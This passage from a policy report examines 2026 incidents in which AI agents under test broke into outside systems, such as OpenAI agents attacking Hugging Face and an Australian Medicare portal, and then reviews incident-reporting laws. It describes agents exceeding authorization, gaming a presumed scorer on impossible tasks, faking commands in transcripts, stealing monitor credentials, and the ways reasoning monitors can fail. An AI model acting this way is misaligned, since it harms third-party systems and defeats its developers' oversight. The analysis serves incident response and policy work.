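| 19 July | Another alarm leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |
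| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs |

In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator access across several groups of servers. They ran commands on 41 servers in all and downloaded four private collections of source code. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to relate to hacking tests, according to Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

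Much of this happened over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### Two halves of the evidence

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events that showed what the intruder had done. The company suspected a tool built for security research but didn't know who was running it.

Hugging Face's analysts first tried to study the log with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the real attack commands in the log made them look like an attack. The analysts switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, and ran it on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face estimates that the work took hours instead of days, and advises other companies to have a model they can run themselves ready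 before an incident. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defence, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. That should help in future incidents, but a victim can't wait for a provider's approval during an attack.

OpenAI had the other half: the agents' transcripts, their messages and the credentials they had collected. But it had not connected any of this with Hugging Face. On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists this contact under 16 July.)

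The alarm on 19 July was about agents in later test runs attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, not Hugging Face's. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had kept in an account with an outside storage service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. It had also come across the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's internal software store.

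This is much better evidence than the office hours and target lists that Anthropic cited for GTG-1002. Although an impostor could plant a network name, and some of the credentials had been publicly visible, both companies had separately found the same credentials and storage account. OpenAI could then read in its transcripts how the agents got them. If the attacker had been running an open-weight model on rented computers, no developer would have had transcripts to check.

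### What delayed the link

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. On 27 June, responders correctly traced the network scan to ExploitGym agents that were using the software store as a message board, but judged that the test could continue. After the store failed in early July, OpenAI removed a shared password, blocked the vulnerable functions and rebuilt the store. Incident response leaders did not know how significant the message board was, and the tests resumed two days after the discovery. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

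OpenAI had treated the takeover as an ordinary security flaw and fixed it, but the fix did not make the agents any less ready to look for another flaw.

Hugging Face's disclosure made the link harder to find because it contained no indicators of compromise. If it had included the name of the storage account, OpenAI could have searched for it. There are good reasons to withhold such details during an investigation, and OpenAI does not state when Hugging Face first noticed them. The two companies could still have compared them privately on 17 July if OpenAI had asked whether its agents were the attackers.

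When a company discloses an attack by unknown AI agents, every developer that runs hacking tests could search its recent transcripts for the victim's name. Doing so might have saved three days in this case. A search for "Hugging Face" alone would return many harmless hits at an AI company, where researchers use it daily, but Wijk and colleagues estimate that by the afternoon of 11 July about 60 per cent of the traffic on the agents' message board concerned the attack.

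### What the agents were after

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them found the message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit did not allow an attack. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the code that counts as proof of success. However, they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained by cheating. They spent days trying to get past this check, although as far as METR could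 tell, OpenAI had not set one up.

The two reports differ on the motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Motive | Agents that mentioned it | Agents for which it came first |
|---|---|---|
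| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 | About 60 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 | About 30 |

Most agents gave both reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail. METR's account still seems more convincing, since an agent that believes its task is impossible has little reason to search for the right answer. The difference matters for prevention because guarding the answer files better would have left most of these agents with a reason to attack, while removing the impossible tasks might have removed that reason.

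Neither report found an intention to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, came to a similar view from the company's logs. He told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". But the agents often recognised that they were going beyond what was allowed. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

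### What outsiders could check

At first, outsiders could check almost nothing about the attack. Fortune (2026) noted on 24 July that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given its exact date. Hugging Face then published a technical timeline based on about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, which gave the public an account of the break-in that did not depend on OpenAI.

METR's access was unusually good for an outside group, but OpenAI controlled it. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and interviewed nine researchers. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much larger one, which brought the total to about 1,300. To test the coverage, they picked 100 messages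 at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

METR accepted no payment, though it used about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information from the report. It limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They could not question the research model or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

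A more serious weakness is that the transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, too long for people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they concede they can't rule out deliberate deception. The US agencies' advice to cross-check with a model from a different family fits this case well. OpenAI might not want a competitor to see its transcripts, but it could run an open-weight model on its own servers, as Hugging Face did.

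The records were not entirely reliable. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs that agents had faked a command or its result in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. The two statements may refer to different logs, and the fakes were small trials, but they show why the US agencies want records that agents cannot reach.

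METR did not examine OpenAI's response, its earlier warnings or its planned remedies, so the public has only OpenAI's word for these. CrowdStrike, a security company, validated key findings, but OpenAI had hired it to assist OpenAI's lawyers. The account of the missed warnings is fairly credible because it embarrasses OpenAI. Claims in OpenAI's favour deserve more caution, such as the finding that the instructions and software used in its products can cut this behaviour more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also changed its description of the research model. In July it called the model pre-release, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but in August it described a prototype that it had never intended to release.

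METR has argued that a full investigation should trace such behaviour to particular training runs and test whether the developer's remedies work. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months.

### Who answers for an agent's attack

Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were involved. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988, and suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

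The comparison is imperfect because Robert Morris deliberately released his program onto other people's computers, while OpenAI meant to contain its agents. But that defence weakens with each warning a company receives, and after 5 July OpenAI knew that its agents could take over a system they were only supposed to use.

### Stopping the agents

At about 01:30 on 12 July, at the height of the attack, many of the agents on the board, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. No responder had stopped them. METR suspects some outside process killed them but does not know which. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

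OpenAI first deliberately stopped the test runs on 19 July. The alarm sounded at 12:03, but responders did not begin ending the runs until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. By the next day, responders had blocked the test entirely and cut outgoing network access. They also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 folders used for messages.

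By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the research model's family and secured the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. Four days later it found and shut down one more saved version. A developer can pause only the copies it knows about, and OpenAI had missed one even though it held all of them itself.

Most of these measures limited what the agents could reach. Few repaired anything.

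| Measure | Did it repair a fault? | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used | Yes | Flaws that nobody had found yet |
| The software store's supplier worked with OpenAI on patches | Yes | The same |
| The companies replaced stolen credentials | No | Data the agents had already copied |
| OpenAI stopped the test and cut network access | No | The agents' readiness to break rules |
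| OpenAI paused training and locked the weights | No | The same readiness, if the model runs again |
| OpenAI expanded its monitoring of reasoning text | No | Anything the monitor misses |

The model's fault arose in training. When OpenAI reviewed old training runs, it found agents that had earned rewards for cheating or for breaking into parts of their environment, and both behaviours had become more common as training went on. A pause gives engineers time to correct this but does not correct it. OpenAI now plans to penalise such behaviour during training, but the US agencies warn that a model could then learn to hide its intentions from the monitor. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI tries to avoid training on the reasoning text, which should reduce that risk.

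### Conditions for restarting

In early July, OpenAI restarted its tests once it had repaired the software store. After the attack, it set stricter conditions for restarting. It decides separately whether to resume each type of work, which must run in a restricted environment with monitoring, review and limited network access. Even lower-risk hacking tests do not restart automatically.

A central part of the new arrangement is a second model that reads the reasoning agents write before they act, along with their actions, and checks for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI aims to notify its staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alarms page someone at any hour, and responders are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

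OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans. But OpenAI knew what to look for when it made this estimate, and on 27 June people received a timely alarm and let the test run. The 30-minute rule may therefore matter more than the monitor, because it makes stopping the default, and responders now need a reason to continue.

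Whether responders keep to the rule will depend on the monitor's false positive rate, which OpenAI's report does not give. Suppose a test launches 30,000 harmless agents. If the monitor wrongly raises a serious alarm for one in 10,000, responders will get about three needless pages. At one in 100, they will get 300 and will probably start dismissing alarms again. OpenAI could measure the rate by running the monitor on old transcripts that people have already judged harmless.

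### Anthropic's older breaches

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during evaluations since April. It had found all three cases by reviewing old test runs.

Hugging Face detected its intruders within days, a week before the developer did. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models breached had not noticed and depended on Anthropic to find out. One likely reason for the difference is that hundreds of agents working on one target leave far more traces than a single test run that strays onto a real system.

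Any breach from April was at least 91 days old when Anthropic went public, slightly longer than logs are typically kept. Unless Anthropic had warned the victim earlier, the victim might have to rely on Anthropic's transcripts, with no log like Hugging Face's to check them against. Developers can shorten this delay by checking every test for contact with outside systems within days of its end, while the owners of those systems still have their logs.

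## Who must be told and when: reporting rules applied to the Medicare portal case

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched its older training and test runs for other victims. In August 2026 it found that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website in June, and on 10 September it told the government. No Australian law set a deadline for this notice. The European, American and Chinese rules would probably not have required it either, though one of them comes close.

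### How the news reached Canberra

The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the government agency Services Australia, where researchers look up totals from Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an experimental model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. OpenAI expected the model to use published statistics, according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). The model had trouble finding the figure and found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It read internal files and source code and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened anyone's medical records.

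Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages the government released on 23 November. The information about the 1 September meeting comes from Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia.

| Date (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
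| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles and does not mention it | 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
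| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The government makes it public | 97 |

Many accounts date the break-in to 18 June, which it still was in the United States.

For the first 54 days, neither side knew about the break-in. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Better monitoring could have shortened this period, but a reporting deadline could not, because a deadline only starts to run once somebody notices something. Kwon told the hearing that an alarm now sounds when a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, and that OpenAI had therefore been able to alert New South Wales to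 another hack within 48 hours (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

The next 29 days are harder to excuse. Kwon explained that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before it spoke to anyone, and conceded that partial information would have been better. Even after the wait, the notice was inaccurate. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. On 18 September, before that statement, officials repeated the email's account in a briefing for their minister.

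OpenAI and the government also described the other affected websites differently. Marles called the agents' contacts with three of them "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later reported that a crime statistics tool in New South Wales had returned system settings and logs, and that agents had used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system in Victoria. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents had tried and failed to get past access controls. OpenAI did not tell the institute until 24 September, two weeks after it told Services Australia, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*.

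The government was partly responsible for the last delay. OpenAI had emailed a report of a "security vulnerability" to an inbox for members of the public who find security flaws. Kwon said his colleagues had seen the matter as technical and looked for technical counterparts. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and then handled the email much like any other tip about a bug, first testing whether the flaw was real. The portal stayed online with the flaw for more than five days after the email arrived. Because OpenAI was reporting that an intruder had already used the flaw, and not just that it existed, the report should have gone straight to the people who investigate break-ins.

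### What the reporting laws require

Reporting laws differ in who must report, what triggers a report and how soon it is due. The EU rules below apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline |
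|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (applies since August 2025) | The model's provider, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" |
| EU general-purpose AI code of practice (voluntary, 2025) | Companies that signed the code, to the same bodies | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches, including the copying of weights | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for the rest |
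| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (in force from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers, to a new state office | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours |
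| China, measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents (in force since November 2025) | Organisations that run networks in China, in most cases to the provincial internet regulator | Incidents graded "relatively major" or worse, for example with direct losses above 5 million yuan | 4 hours for most; 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

An Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It has the same 72-hour deadline as New York's law and much the same definition (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

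California's definition has four parts. Two cover physical injury or death, caused either by a model that has escaped control or by someone who obtained its weights without permission. The third covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if no harm results, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

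China also has rules specifically for generative AI, in force since 2023. Companies that offer generative AI services to the public must report illegal content and users who break the law with the service. The rules do not cover a model that a company only tests internally.

### The Medicare break-in under each rule

The break-in doesn't fit the AI Act's list of harms. As far as OpenAI and the government know, it injured nobody and exposed no personal data. A statistics portal is hardly critical infrastructure, and Services Australia itself took it offline.

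The EU code, which OpenAI signed in 2025, is a closer fit because an agent that runs commands on a government server has arguably caused a serious cybersecurity breach. But the reporting duty may not apply, because the model was internal and the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The code does, however, also expect companies to manage risks during development. If the duty did apply, OpenAI would have had to notify the EU in writing within five days, and the Australian government would have depended on someone to pass the information on.

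The Hugging Face attack raised the same doubt about definitions. OpenAI did report it to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. The European Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they aren't binding.

Without an injury, only the deception part of California's definition could apply. The published accounts describe an agent getting past Services Australia's blocks, but not deceiving OpenAI. Fischer and Presta find that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the state's definition. The agents that faked commands or results during the Hugging Face attack perhaps came closest, but a prosecutor would also have to show that this deception made a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's law was not yet in force, and the result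 would be the same under its definition.

The Chinese measures don't apply to a portal in Australia. The operator of a portal in China would have to report the same kind of incident if the damage was large enough. The measures put the duty on whoever runs the affected network, so the developer of the intruding agent wouldn't have to report it. Australia's privacy law similarly requires an organisation that holds personal data to report certain breaches of that data, and this incident involved no such breach. Officials told their minister on 18 September that the incident had no regulatory implications.

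### A theft of weights that has hurt nobody

Suppose an engineer at a California company copies the complete weights of its best public model and takes them to a buyer abroad. The company finds out a month later. Nobody has yet used the copy to hurt anyone.

| Rule | Must the company report the theft? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Doubtful, unless the loss counts as serious harm to property |
| EU code of practice | Yes, within five days, if the company has signed |
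| California, SB 53 | No, because nobody has died or suffered an injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, for the same reason |
| China's measures | No, because the network is in California; a company in China would probably have to report if its direct losses were large enough |

California's law mentions the theft of weights but requires developers to report it only once it has led to a death or bodily injury. By then the stolen copy may have been in use for months. The developer would also have to learn that its model contributed to the harm, which is unlikely if the thief runs the copy privately. The report would come too late for Californian officials to warn other laboratories that the same buyer might be approaching their engineers.

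New York could have closed this gap. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 covered thefts of weights that showed an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not the harm had happened. The state then brought the law into line with California's narrower definition, so companies have one definition to follow instead of two.

The EU code treats the copying of weights as reportable in itself, which is a better rule than a harm threshold for the theft of a leading model's weights. A harm threshold keeps trivial events out of a small office's inbox, and an injury is easier to establish than an increase in risk. But this kind of theft is serious enough to report even before harm occurs, and rare enough that the reports wouldn't burden the office, which could easily handle one a year.

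### When the clock starts

A rule with a shorter deadline can allow a later report if the deadline starts running later. If the Californian company notices a suspicious transfer on 10 March and confirms the theft on 20 March, a rule that allows five days from a reasonable suspicion requires a report by 15 March. A rule that allows three days from confirmation does not require one until 23 March, and it gives the company a reason to delay confirming the theft.

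The EU code's reporting deadline runs from when a company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the code also covers cases where the company only reasonably suspects this. SB 53's deadline runs from the discovery of the incident. Under either wording, the starting point could be disputed when software flags a transcript before a person looks at it, as happened in OpenAI's review.

If every rule had covered the Medicare break-in, and its clock had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by these dates:

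| Deadline | Report due |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | 13 August |
| 72 hours | 15 August |
| 5 days | 17 August |
| 15 days | 27 August |
| OpenAI's actual notice | 10 September |

All of these dates fall before Altman's meeting with Marles, so any of the deadlines would have been a large improvement. For this incident, whether the definition covers the event matters more than whether the deadline is three days or fifteen.

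OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters in October that the company contacts an affected organisation immediately once it is "confident" that it has identified something, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. This current promise has no deadline, and the company decides when it is confident. OpenAI could fairly claim that it kept the same promise in the Medicare case because it became confident on 9 September. A law could set a firmer starting point, such as the moment when an employee has reasonable grounds to believe that an agent has entered someone else's system.

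### What the American government asks for

Congress has passed no law that clearly requires companies to report such incidents. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that this was still the case. The federal government has relied on promises and demands instead.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, committing to four layers of controls and audits. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor might discover an unreported incident, but that would not create a duty to tell the victim.

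In October the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that it then put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a disclosure process. No statute backs this demand, so a company would break no law by ignoring it, though few AI companies would want to offend an administration that buys their products and could restrict them. It would also be hard to prove that a disclosure came too late, because the task force did not say from what point "immediately" is measured.

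The key practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published the day after the task force's first formal meeting are also voluntary. They would have covered the Medicare break-in, since a control incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer. They don't cover the engineer's theft, because the weights were copied by a person rather than an agent. The task force's broader demand, which extends to breaches and hacks, would presumably include the theft. Under both arrangements, the reports would go to American officials, and a foreign victim like Services Australia would have no right to be told.

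### Twenty visa applications

In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed real visa applications with the US State Department. The model's task was to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

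None of the laws above would have required that report. Hoefer thinks the episode looks like a full control incident, which is the better reading under the federal definition. The model left the practice environment its operator had set up and acted on a live government system, which compromises the limits of the task even if the result was 20 useless forms. Some people would call the episode a near miss because it did no lasting harm. The better reading also depends on the word "significant", and an official who considered the forms too trivial to be significant would have to classify the case as a near miss or leave it out altogether.

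A clearer near miss would be if a model filled in the form on the live website but failed to submit it because the connection dropped. The OECD instead classifies events by harm, calling an event that has led to harm an "AI incident" and one that could plausibly do so an "AI hazard". Under that scheme, the 20 applications could count as a hazard even though the model completed every step. Two agencies could therefore file the same event under different headings and later disagree about how common incidents are.

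Events like this are worth collecting, whatever they are called, because they resemble more serious ones. The visa model's practice form didn't load, the Medicare model couldn't find its figure, and many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had impossible tasks. In each case, an agent that couldn't finish its work by the permitted route looked for another and found a real system belonging to someone else. Three cases don't prove a rule, but a safety engineer who had seen the first report in May might have checked what her own agents did when they couldn't complete a task. Early reporting could also have helped in the visa case itself, since someone who caught the applications in May could have prevented those in August.

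Hoefer mentions research by GovAI, a think tank, that recommends extending reporting to near misses and finding ways to encourage early and candid reports. Companies currently have little reason to report near misses voluntarily. Nobody was hurt who might complain, so the authorities would never discover the failure unless the company reported it.

### Australia's plan

On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare case. One, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. This trigger includes no injury or damage threshold, so it could capture the events that the American and European definitions miss.

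Albanese spoke of mandatory reporting as settled, and he plans a regulator that can impose significant penalties. But the bill will not reach Parliament until next year, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Until the law changes, companies decide for themselves whether to tell the Australian government anything. The government has not said how many hours or days companies will have to report, and it has not published the review.

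Two of the recommendations could conflict. One is to protect companies that promptly report incidents and near misses, much as Australia already limits how agencies may use what companies tell them about cyberattacks. The other is to explore a criminal offence for a developer that "fails to take reasonable steps" to prevent harm by its model. The threat of prosecution would probably make first reports shorter and later, because a company's lawyers would be wary of letting engineers write candidly. The law could reduce this risk by barring prosecutors from using a prompt report as evidence, while leaving them free to prove the same facts from logs and witnesses.

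Prosecution also depends on someone reporting the crime. The Australian Federal Police had not investigated the Medicare break-in because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

### One form for every country

By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. If every country designs its own report, a company in that position will have to describe similar events in dozens of formats, and governments will struggle to compare the reports. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) offers a common format with 29 criteria, including what happened, how severe the harm was, whom it affected and what kind of AI system was involved. Countries can adopt the format and keep their own laws about when to use it.

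Governments might accept it because of that last feature, which also means it can't do much alone. A common form would not have made the Medicare break-in reportable in California, but it would let an Australian official and a European one see that they were dealing with the same failure.

OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day searching 50 petabytes of old records for incidents. Reporting each one it finds must be cheap by comparison, so the cost of paperwork is a fairly weak objection to reporting rules. That cost matters more for smaller companies, but California and New York limit their rules to developers of very large models.

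Without a harm threshold, the reporting duty could produce too many reports. If a laboratory runs a million agent tasks a day and one in 10,000 breaks some limit in a minor way, it would have 100 events to report every day, and officials would soon stop reading them. A sensible rule would require an individual report for any entry into an outsider's system and a monthly table of minor near misses, with counts by type and a few examples.

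The objection about secrecy is stronger. Until 15 September the Medicare portal had a flaw that let anyone run commands on its server, so a public report before then would have invited other attackers to exploit it. The first notice should therefore go confidentially to the affected organisation and its government. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law. Hoefer points out that a candid report would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when.

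Victims also like secrecy, which can leave the public uninformed for longer than security requires. An official at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the break-in without mutual agreement. OpenAI names affected organisations only if they agree, and otherwise publishes only a general account. A fixed publication date, perhaps 30 days after the victim has closed the flaw, would keep the details private during the repair without leaving the decision to OpenAI and the victim, who are both embarrassed by the news.

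Lehane made the strongest case for waiting when he said that some governments want a deep analysis first, while others want to know as soon as the company does. A premature report can be wrong, and officials may act on the mistake, but the Medicare notice shows that a late report can be wrong too. A correction would have helped the minister. The EU code deals with this by asking for a brief initial report, updates at least every four weeks while the incident is open, and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved. Governments can then act on the first report or wait for the later ones if they want more analysis.

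A first notice needs little information. On 13 August OpenAI could presumably have told Services Australia that one of its agents had run commands on the statistics server early on 19 June, that it was still working out what the agent had read, and that the agency should preserve its logs. Preserving the logs was urgent because, if the agency kept them for the typical 90 days, those from the break-in would have expired on 17 September. A notice on 13 August would have given the agency five weeks to save them, instead of the seven days it had after the email of 10 September. On 18 September agency staff were still going through logs to check whether OpenAI's account was complete.

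## Sharing information between rival companies and rival states

Reporting laws set out when a company must inform an authority. None of the laws applied to the Medicare case requires a company to warn its competitors, although the same attacker may target them next. In 2026 the US government tried to organise warnings about distillation between competing companies. It also agreed with China to set up a communication line for AI incidents.

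### The official response to distillation

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4, on "adversarial distillation". It described coordinated campaigns, mostly from China, that used proxy accounts and jailbreaking (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). The Next Web reported that the government would share intelligence about foreign campaigns with American AI companies and explore ways to hold the perpetrators accountable. Officials also wanted developers to share more information, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026).

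The memorandum addresses agencies, so participation by companies is voluntary. A later presidential memorandum on military AI, NSPM-11, likewise directs officials to work with "willing private-sector companies" on protecting models, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. NSTM-4's central claim, which PC Gamer quotes, is that the government "has information indicating" industrial-scale campaigns. Readers cannot check this claim. The detailed figures circulating at the time came from Anthropic.

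On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published advisory AA26-251A, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu). It also lists which American models each company targeted and how each disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls it the government's most detailed public account so far. MeriTalk reports that the agencies count billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, and that the targets include versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

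The NSA, FBI and CISA accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. But they allege, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop, that unauthorised distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the strategy of the companies behind these campaigns. CyberInsider reports that the agencies also think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

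CISA's announcement, reprinted in Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, says the advisory is meant to raise awareness. A provider can check its own traffic for the attackers' disguises. Cloud companies have reason to do the same, because they were among the routes the laboratories used, along with resellers known as "transfer stations", according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a summary on thenote.app.

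Anthropic named seven laboratories two days after the advisory, and five of them are on both lists. Only the agencies named StepFun, and only Anthropic named Xiaomi and SenseTime, so the agencies evidently did more than copy Anthropic's findings. But the five shared names are not independent confirmation, because officials had promised in April to work with American companies to identify such campaigns (PBS News, 2026), and the companies hold the traffic data.

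China's embassy called the April claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and its commerce ministry dismissed the September advisory as groundless.

There is good reason to doubt that accusations deter anyone. Anthropic dates Alibaba's largest campaign to May, June and July, just after the memorandum. By Anthropic's count, extraction fell in October, after the company had changed its product. A laboratory with mostly Chinese customers may also lose little when the US government publicly accuses it. The IAPS policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) argued that NSTM-4 needed specific accountability mechanisms and a link to controls on advanced chips.

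Congress has considered a stronger measure, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. It would require the government to assess such campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill the day before the memorandum came out. Sanctions would hurt a laboratory more than bad publicity would, but a president may not want to use them. Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that Trump was preparing to seek economic concessions in Beijing when the memorandum appeared.

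### What rivals can tell each other

Warnings can help even if they deter nobody, because a provider that knows what to look for can close accounts sooner. What a company can safely share depends on what the information reveals.

| Item | Example | What it reveals about customers | What it reveals about detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators of compromise | Network addresses, domains, payment cards | Honest people who use the same address or card | Little, though attackers abandon an address once they know it is on a list |
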